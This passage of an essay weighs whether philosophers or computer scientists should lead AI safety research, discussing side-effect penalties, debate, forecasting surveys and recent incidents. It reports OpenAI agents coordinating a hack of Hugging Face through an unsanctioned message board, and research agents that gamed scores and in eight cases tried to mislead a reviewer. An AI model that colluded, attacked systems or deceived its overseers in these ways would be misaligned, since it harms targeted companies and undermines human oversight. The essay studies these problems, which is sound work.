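Their discussion of side effects shows that turning a worry into a research problem takes more than naming it. A designer could penalise a robot for knocking over vases, but nobody can list every possible kind of damage. The obvious general solution is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the room moves further from its starting state. But that gives the robot a reason to prevent all change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That fails when doing nothing is destructive, for instance when the robot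 is already carrying a heavy box.

Another approach is to penalise influence. One measure of influence is empowerment, the most information that an agent's possible actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings. An agent locked in a small room has less empowerment than one with the key. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalised for influence might also smash a vase now to lose the option of smashing it later.

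None of these proposals solved the problem, but each was specific enough for researchers to see how it failed. Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether it can estimate how unreliable it is on noisy or accented speech. Those who argue for technical leadership expect it to produce specific proposals and experiments like these, and the philosophers of the time had offered engineers little like them.

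Amodei and colleagues built on earlier work, though. *Superintelligence* had already discussed badly chosen objectives, and *Mind the Gap!* describes their paper as having "operationalized" the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They acknowledged that Bostrom's institute had studied related issues, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had done so "at a more philosophical level". Because they kept to concrete problems, their classification has no heading for the treacherous turn, Bostrom's main reason for distrusting tests.

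### Ten alignment failures

In 2016 the robot was imaginary and most of the experiments were proposals, but researchers now have real misbehaviour to study. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 700 agents took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026).

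The incident strengthens the case for computer scientists because its causes may lie in how the agent was trained. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder reports that this includes checking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes. A philosopher may be able to explain why an agent would have a reason to break its rules, but tracing this agent's actions back to its training takes technical skill.

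Researchers can also now test remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do some of this research. They chose ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each one, they picked a small model whose weights anyone can download and three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure the failure.

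Teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to reduce each failure. An agent would read the research literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and receive a score. The agents could see one another's results, and each team could work for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model scored 60% on a benchmark before training and 90% afterwards, the method had closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores across benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of one gap and none of another would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 45%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark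 hidden from the agents to see whether the improvements carried over to it.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, given up to eight hours each, proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so a team of five agents would have cost roughly $130 by then, not counting the processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost them $1,200.

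This comparison favors the agents. The people never saw how their ideas scored, so they could not improve them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, against about four human proposals per failure, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap while six people averaged 20%. But it also says the best agent method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so one person must have closed roughly two thirds of the gap. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

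Thirty runs in which the agents started from human ideas did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. The agents still relied on human work, since every run began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that human researchers had already published.

The last test was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, so that figure may overstate how well the new training would work elsewhere.

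The experiment supports the 2016 bet that researchers could study safety by experiment, but it does less to support the case for computer scientists themselves. If agents can search for training methods this cheaply, people's skill at devising them matters less and deciding what to measure matters more. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. Choosing a benchmark is partly conceptual work. Chen and colleagues define deception, for example, as a model's stating something it "privately knows to be false" under pressure, which presupposes some account of what a model knows.

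The result also fits Wei Dai's expectation that AI will speed up other intellectual work more than philosophy. Agents can improve a score quickly, but they need somebody to supply one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported that agents outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, another problem with a measurable answer. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, or to failures that have no benchmark yet.

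The experiment also does not rule out a treacherous turn. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of cheating is weak evidence about a system that would try.

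### Who pays the builders

People who build AI may have a financial stake in whether it is judged dangerous. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* raises the question of how far to trust people whose livelihoods depend on investing in AI, and equally those whose livelihoods depend on protecting others from it. People in the first group may play down dangers that would delay a product, or exaggerate the power of what they sell, while those in the second may exaggerate dangers that justify their grants.

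The investigation of the Hugging Face incident illustrates how such an interest can matter even when nobody lies. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms. The incident lasted two months, but the outside researchers could examine only the week of the attack on Hugging Face. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days in total. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit whose chief scientist took part in the investigation. He said that it covered a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication and set an important precedent.

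A report containing only true sentences can still mislead if the company under investigation chose what the investigators saw. The investigators also acknowledged that their work depends on good relations with companies, so even outsiders have some reason to be tactful.

Sending philosophers instead would not have helped, because they would have needed the same logs and more time to understand them. Giving independent technical researchers more access is a better remedy. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

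Publication is another partial remedy. Anthropic has an interest in finding that Claude is good at safety research, but Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on small models. They cannot repeat the test on the early version of Opus 4.8 unless Anthropic gives them access to it.

### The driver and the company

Being good at building a system does not make someone good at judging what it will do in society. Raji and Dobbe (2024) made this objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which compares three of the five problems with real cases. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. News reports concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. But the human operator who was supposed to take over was looking at her phone, and Uber's managers rarely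 used the system they had for checking on operators. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

Their medical example is an advisory system built on IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years. The system used guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patients' records. When a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers, the evidence for it came from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

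Raji and Dobbe conclude that such failures rarely come down to a technical malfunction, and that a small group of developers should not decide alone what counts as safe. They are right about the second point. On the first, the Uber case involved a technical failure as well as a human one, since a car that had recognised the pedestrian would not have needed an attentive operator. Technical researchers can also reply that people could have stopped the car but didn't, whereas the fear about superintelligence is that people would be unable to stop it. Getting the design right from the start matters more as systems become more capable.

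The recent incident gives each side some support. OpenAI's agents did things nobody had told them to do, which is a technical problem. But The Indian Express also reports that this went unnoticed for two months, which is the kind of organisational failure Raji and Dobbe describe. To prevent such failures, a company needs people who understand institutions, and most computer scientists have no training in how institutions work.

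### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Leading computer scientists also disagree about the danger itself. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, have publicly stated their concern. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for that work, thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

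Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all know how to build and train neural networks as well as almost anyone alive. So a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain why they disagree about the size of the risk, and learning more would probably not lead them to agree. Someone who wants to defer to computer scientists on this question must first decide which ones to believe, on grounds other than technical knowledge.

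Defenders of technical leadership can reply that experts in every science disagree about what nobody has yet observed, and that experiments gradually settle such disputes. This is partly right. In 2016 people could only argue about whether capable AI agents would try to deceive the people checking their work, but ten years later Chen and colleagues could count attempts. However, LeCun and Hinton disagree mainly about future systems, and experiments on current ones will settle their dispute only if the two are similar enough.

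Some of the disagreement is about how to word a fair survey question about AI, which no experiment on an AI system will show. Dietterich, who had asked Bostrom for experiments, later objected to a survey that asked AI researchers to estimate the chance of human extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that this framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Etzioni's question had the opposite fault, since it left the threat out.

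## The case for dividing the work among disciplines

Some researchers think that no single discipline should lead the whole study of superintelligence risk, because the risk depends on questions from different fields. A philosopher can show that a voting rule has odd results, and a computer scientist can test whether a training method works, but neither has usually studied how people behave when a machine tries to persuade them.

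People who agree on this can still want different arrangements. One is to divide the work by question, so that philosophers decide what a system should aim at and computer scientists work out how to make it do so. Another is to have people from several disciplines work on the same question. The most ambitious is to widen the field so that social scientists, economists and lawyers have the same standing as everyone else.

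### Aims and methods

Dividing the work by question is the simplest arrangement. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, broke alignment into three tasks: define human values satisfactorily, gather data about people's values that fits the definition, and find algorithms that learn reliably from the data. Philosophers could do the first task, social scientists the second and computer scientists the third, each using their own methods.

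But somebody has to define values, and many alignment researchers have gone ahead without a definition. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. Two annotators answered a list of questions about each paper. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 91% did not say whose values they meant, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.

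The substitution matters because preferences and values can conflict. Someone may value honesty and still prefer the more flattering of two answers, and a system trained on that choice will learn to flatter.

These figures need some caution. All four starting papers are about training systems on human preferences or feedback, so the papers citing them were likely to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues also report about 85% agreement between annotators, but the rates they list for fifteen questions average about 70%. The finding about preferences is firmer than the one about missing definitions, because annotators agreed over 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but 75% of the time on whether it defined values.

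Some alignment researchers leave out the definition on purpose. One group that Smart and colleagues quote assumed that nobody has to solve the hard philosophical questions about values before making a superhuman AI researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe. That order is reasonable if people can recognise a catastrophe without first agreeing about values. They could probably recognise extinction, but it is less clear that they could recognise a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

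More fundamentally, the work is hard to divide by question because, as Irving and Askell point out, any alignment scheme is both a training algorithm and a proposed definition of what being aligned means. With a definition like Yudkowsky's, for example, the engineer still has to decide what counts as thinking better, and may change the definition in doing so if the philosopher has handed it over and left.

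### Debates with a human judge

Having different disciplines work on the same question avoids this handover. Irving is a computer scientist and Askell trained as a philosopher, and their main example is a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems are rewarded only for winning. Irving and Askell hope that lying will lose, because the opponent can expose it, and that the judge can therefore reach answers she could not have found alone.

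Whether debate works depends on the judge as well as the machines. It might help a judge do much better than she would unaided if she corrects her biases once somebody points them out. But if she likes to hear them confirmed, she would reward the machines for confirming them, and debate would make her answers worse. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but they did not know on which side people fall.

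AI systems in 2019 could not hold such debates in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people take the machines' place. In one prototype, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One player told the truth and the other lied, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. In informal play the honest player usually won, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture until one pixel could settle the dispute.

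A judge could win by asking both players to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds. This is hard for a human liar but might be easy for a machine, so the experiment could measure how badly people lie instead of how well debate works.

An informal debate between experts went wrong in another way. Laypeople judged the debate, which was on a question about theoretical computer science. Even the layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different question, a judge could interrupt to ask for explanations, and all the judges identified the liar. Two informal debates prove little about the method, but they show how easily a small detail of the set-up can decide the result.

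People who design experiments on human subjects have far more experience with such problems than most machine learning researchers. Irving and Askell concluded that a background in machine learning was not enough for this work, and they announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to do it. Current AI systems can argue in ordinary language, so people no longer need to stand in for them in experiments, but researchers still need to know how human judges behave.

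Vincent Conitzer's work since the Phoenix talk includes a longer collaboration. At Duke he worked with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others on building people's moral judgements into algorithms, including one that matches kidney donors with patients. Such a project needs an efficient way to find matches, a survey of which patients people would put first, and an argument about which of those judgements should count. The survey may find that most people would put a heavy drinker behind someone who rarely drinks, but that does not show that a hospital should do the same.

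Conitzer now directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University and holds a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The lab studies how advanced AI agents might cooperate, a subject that overlaps with Wei Dai's list of problems for philosophers. This shows that a computer scientist can build a career on questions shared with philosophy. But Conitzer was already an established professor when he wrote about the Phoenix talk, and a graduate student would take a bigger risk by working on them.

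Having a philosopher on the team doesn't guarantee that a paper will define its terms either. Askell, a philosopher, was the first author of one of the four papers from which Smart and colleagues started, and so helped to establish the literature in which they found so few definitions.

### Where AI safety ends

People who want a wider field think even a mixed team may be studying too narrow a problem. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, companies and laws around it. They also observed that big AI companies were funding safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harms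 from current systems.

That November, Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he came away thinking that deep technical work needs an "equally robust" understanding of incentives and power. His proposal gives the two equal weight, unlike Irving and Askell's, in which social scientists mainly help to test methods that machine learning researchers have devised.

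Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to the wider field of AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. By this definition, work on biased hiring software counts as much as work on machines that might seize power. They oppose treating AI safety as mainly about catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering. They are not dismissing catastrophes, since Kirk-Giannini also co-wrote the survey of arguments for catastrophic risk with Bales and D'Alessandro.

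Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, and whom governments consult as experts. In the United States, for example, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination and bias among the harms that safety measures should address, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, concentrated on catastrophes. An expert on discrimination had a much clearer role in discussing the Blueprint than in discussing the bill.

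The definition of AI safety is more useful for deciding who may join the field than for deciding what the field should do first. Suppose one project would stop lenders' software from wrongly rejecting thousands of people, and another has a very small chance of preventing human extinction. Both count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge such projects on their merits, but the two communities disagree about what those merits are. The definition also classifies projects by their aim. A mathematician who worked out how neural networks reason, purely from curiosity, would not be doing AI safety, though her results might prevent more harm than most AI safety work.

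Many people who study present harms have a more practical objection to sharing a field with people who worry about extinction. They complain that talk of extinction "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that this assumes a fixed supply of attention. If the two fields each get 50 units of attention and a scare about extinction raises the total to 150, safety could take 90 and still leave ethics with 60, 10 more than before.

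Häggström cites two early attempts to test whether AI safety research takes attention and resources away from AI ethics. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023, after two widely publicised open letters about extreme risks. The other was an experiment in which people who had first learned about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. He warns that neither is conclusive, since much else about AI was in the news in 2023. He is also a mathematician who works mostly on AI safety. Still, people who say that safety research harms ethics research in this way should have some evidence for it, and the evidence so far suggests the opposite.

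### What the groups write, and with whom

One researcher used discourse analysis to compare what technical and philosophical authors write about the ethics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as intelligent as people. This involved reading 81 articles and books closely and sorting their claims into themes. Of these texts, 38 came from a database that engineers use, 39 from one that philosophers use, and 4 from both. The researcher called the first group "technicians" and the second "philosophy-adjacent disciplines", which also included theology and anthropology.

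Both groups treated existential risk as the central problem, thought that people have duties to future generations, and wanted a better understanding of consciousness. But the technicians wanted technical experts to have more authority, because they feared that politicians would respond to public alarm with short-sighted decisions. The philosophical authors favoured democratic control and doubted that anyone can be an expert on a machine that nobody has built. The technicians were also more willing to believe that a very intelligent machine could discover moral facts.

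This gives some support to dividing the work, since the technicians tended to trust technicians and the philosophers did not. But the comparison is rough, because the researcher sorted texts by database rather than by their authors' training. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, appears in both groups and makes much the same point in each, that explicit rules leave loopholes. The researcher began collecting texts in 2019, so the corpus also predates the chatbots that both groups can now study together.

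The other comparison is much larger and concerns collaboration. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords, and then a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

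Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side, with about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two. If the sides were equally large and people chose co-authors without regard to side, the figure would be about 50%. The gap is wide, but its size is uncertain because, by their definitions, 51% of the authors were "mixed", having written on both subjects. The percentages they give for each side add up to 83.1% only if the calculation had two groups and no mixed one.

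Yet someone who has written only safety papers cannot have shared a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. The collaborations across the divide must therefore include authors who have written both, whom the calculation assigned to one side. A different rule for assigning them would give a different percentage.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between safety and ethics research depend on a few people. In a network that connects co-authors, the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing with a great many others. Stronger evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each side were within five steps of each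 other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

None of this directly measures how often philosophers work with computer scientists. All the papers come from AI conferences, and many people who study bias in software are computer scientists. So part of the divide is probably between computer scientists, and adding philosophers to a team would not close that part.

### What sharing costs

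When several disciplines share the work, no one may be responsible for an important step. Suppose psychologists show that people are good at judging debates between humans, and engineers successfully train two AI systems to debate. The safety of the result still depends on whether people judge debates between machines as well as debates between humans, which neither group has tested. Irving and Askell list this among their reasons to worry, and their greatest fear is that experiments will lead people to accept a method that does not work. Smart and colleagues describe a similar gap in the alignment literature, where researchers leave the question of whose values to use to others, who may not take it up.

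The best remedy is to make one person answerable for the whole claim that a system is safe, including the places where one discipline's work meets another's. This brings back a leader, but only for a single project. A psychologist could lead a project about debate, for example, and a computer scientist one about reward hacking.

Reviewers are another obstacle. If philosophers and computer scientists would each accept one joint paper in four, and their judgements were independent, a journal that needed both to approve would accept only one in sixteen. Roytburg and Miller recommend review panels drawn from both communities. Such panels would help if each reviewer assessed the part she understood, but they could make matters worse if every reviewer had a veto. It is hard to tell how often reviewers are to blame. Fewer than one in ten of the papers in *Mind the Gap!* matched both sets of keywords,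 but conference proceedings contain only accepted papers, so the shortage might just as well be due to few submissions as to many rejections.

Dividing the work also saves the time that people from different disciplines need to understand each other. Ethics researchers talk about transparency and safety researchers about interpretability, though both are trying to make opaque systems easier to understand. An engineer told to make a model "just" may not know what to change. Six months spent learning each other's vocabulary is 5% of a ten-year project but half of a one-year project, so anyone who expects superintelligence soon has a reason to prefer teams that already share a vocabulary.

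Roytburg and Miller suggest saving some of that time by giving both communities the same test. To pass, a model might have to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and also treat different social groups fairly. Researchers could then work on the same model without first agreeing on what "alignment" means, though somebody would still have to choose the standard of fairness.

Teams can also save time by sharing only the questions that need more than one discipline. Philosophers can work out the consequences of a voting rule and engineers can speed up a training run without each other's help. But deciding what a human judge should see before she approves a machine's answer takes several disciplines, because it depends on what the machine can do, how people reason and what counts as a good answer. Failing to explain such a question across disciplines can lose more time than it saves. In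 Irving and Askell's first debate, the honest expert knew the right answer but lost because nobody had checked that the judge understood the question.

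## How accurate each group's judgements have been

Philosophers and computer scientists both claim good judgement about AI as well as relevant knowledge. Philosophers say they reason carefully about things nobody can observe yet, and computer scientists say they know what machines can do. Members of both groups have been making predictions since the 1950s and 1960s, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

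### Simon and Dreyfus

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in 1985 nobody was close to building such a machine.

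Simon's colleagues were optimistic too. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the proposal for the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that introduced the term "artificial intelligence". The organisers thought that in two months ten well-chosen scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. The organisers included the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. Their plan divided the problem sensibly and cited earlier successes.

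Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers' prediction would have looked like the most reliable one available at the time, yet it was wildly wrong. They suggest that the organisers were used to solving complicated problems by starting with simple models, and assumed the same approach would work for language. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could do, and nobody had yet realised that what people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, might be much harder for a machine.

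Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, ridiculed AI researchers' claims in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that the field's optimism would fade and said that decent chess programs were still a long way off. He had noticed that AI researchers tended to have an early success, make lofty claims, run into unexpected difficulties and end up disappointed.

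Dreyfus expected this pattern to continue because he thought computers worked too differently from people to cope with ambiguous human language, which people interpret using context, or to recognise objects, which people do through processes they are not aware of. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often right, and for the right reasons.

He went wrong by taking his argument too far. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, that nobody could work directly towards building an intelligent machine, and that researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. By 2014, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. They can now also hold conversations.

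Bales and colleagues point out that machine learning has moved beyond many of the methods Dreyfus attacked. He was largely right about hand-written symbolic programs, which he thought would fail and which researchers largely gave up on. But the neural networks that replaced them also run on digital computers, so he was wrong about what such computers could do.

Nearly fifty years later, Dreyfus gave much the same verdict on AI as he had in 1965. Müller and Bostrom invited him to answer a questionnaire in late 2012 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but he refused, saying that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Within four years, deep learning had succeeded with speech, images and Go. Someone who always expects AI to disappoint will be right for as long as it does, so Dreyfus's reasons in 1965 are better evidence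 of good judgement than his conclusion.

Dreyfus's success is only one case, and Armstrong and colleagues chose it because it was famous. People remember Dreyfus partly because he turned out to be right, and they may have forgotten other philosophers who were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues accept that computer scientists in 1965 had good reasons to ignore an outsider who contradicted them, and that most outsiders' predictions about AI fail. They conclude that the computer scientists should have been less certain and checked whether the pattern Dreyfus described was continuing.

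Many philosophical arguments are even harder to score. In a 1980 paper, John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing, so his argument sets no limit on what machines will do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless derived some predictions from the intuitions behind it, including that researchers who built programs out of labelled symbols such as "red" and "block" would not succeed. They count this prediction as correct, but they derived it in 2014, when they already knew that the approach had declined, and Searle had not committed himself to it in those terms.

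Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for experts and 27 years for non-experts. Over a third of all the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This pattern held for experts, non-experts and people whose predicted dates had already passed.

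The similar spread of predictions is no evidence that expertise helped, but it does not prove that expertise was useless, since two groups can disagree equally among themselves and still differ in accuracy. Research on expert judgement suggests why expertise may not have helped. Experts do best on repetitive tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, such as weather forecasting. Nobody can practise predicting the first human-level AI, which handicaps philosophers and computer scientists equally.

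### Polling the experts

In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported an early survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. When asked how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence, 17% of them chose twenty years, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Computer scientists were already divided about the danger four decades before Bostrom's book.

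Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which they sent out in 2012 and 2013, is the closest thing to a direct comparison between philosophers and computer scientists. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They polled four groups separately:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Dreyfus was a keynote speaker
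- people at two Oxford conferences in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one on its impacts and risks
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers
- the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
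|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

People at the philosophy conference thought an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, was more than twice as likely as the most-cited authors did, although the two groups' median dates for high-level machine intelligence were only two years apart. Müller and Bostrom note the difference between the groups they call theoretical (the conferences) and the technical ones. But the survey doesn't support the conclusion that philosophers worry more than computer scientists.

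Only 20 of the survey's 170 respondents named philosophy as their main discipline, while 107 named computer science. Even if all 20 had been at the philosophy conference, they would have given fewer than half of its 43 replies.

Müller and Bostrom class the participants from the AGI conferences as theoretical, but also say that the vast majority did technical work. This group gave the highest estimate of catastrophe in the survey. Interest in the subject explains this better than discipline does, since these people had chosen to attend meetings about general AI or its risks. They also supplied 42% of the replies, which pulls the overall figures towards their views. If each of the four groups counted equally, the average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome would fall from 31% to about 28%.

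People also had different reasons to reply. The conference participants knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised or hosted their meetings. The most-cited authors received an email saying that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book with "Dangers" in its subtitle, and anyone who found the idea silly could easily ignore the email. Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether sceptics had stayed away by pressing 28 people who had not replied. They found no sign of this in the predicted dates of the three who then answered, but three is far too few to rule it out.

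Predictions about machine intelligence seem to depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. In 2006, prominent AI researchers and others met at Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary of the original project. Of 123 people who voted, 41% said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's later survey, only 4% of respondents said that high-level machine intelligence would never reach a 50% probability. Doing most jobs is a lower bar than simulating every aspect of intelligence, which may explain much of the difference.

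The dates cannot be scored yet. Within every group, the standard deviation of the years given for a 50% chance was more than a century, partly because people could choose any year up to 5000. With that much spread, a two-year difference between medians means little. Müller and Bostrom say they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to get well-founded predictions.

However, it is now possible to start to judge the answers to another of their questions, about which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The most capable systems today are neural networks trained on very large datasets with fast hardware, so most respondents missed each of these main ingredients of later progress. Müller and Bostrom found no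 significant differences between the groups here, except that 46% of the AGI participants and none of the most-cited authors chose whole-brain emulation. On this question, neither the theorists nor the technical researchers had noticeably better foresight.

### Forecasts since 2016

AI Impacts has run a much larger survey four times, but only of AI researchers. It published the latest round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

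The main survey question is when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a year, whereas Etzioni's poll offered only broad ranges. The predicted year has moved closer with each survey.

| Survey round | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

This pattern suggests that AI researchers have tended to underestimate progress. A good forecaster may revise a date often, but the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. If she expects next year's news to make her date earlier, she should move it now. Three revisions in the same direction are not many, and different people answered in different years, but a total shift of 19 years over an eight-year period is large.

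The 2024 answers also conflict. The 50% date for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. The organisers do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

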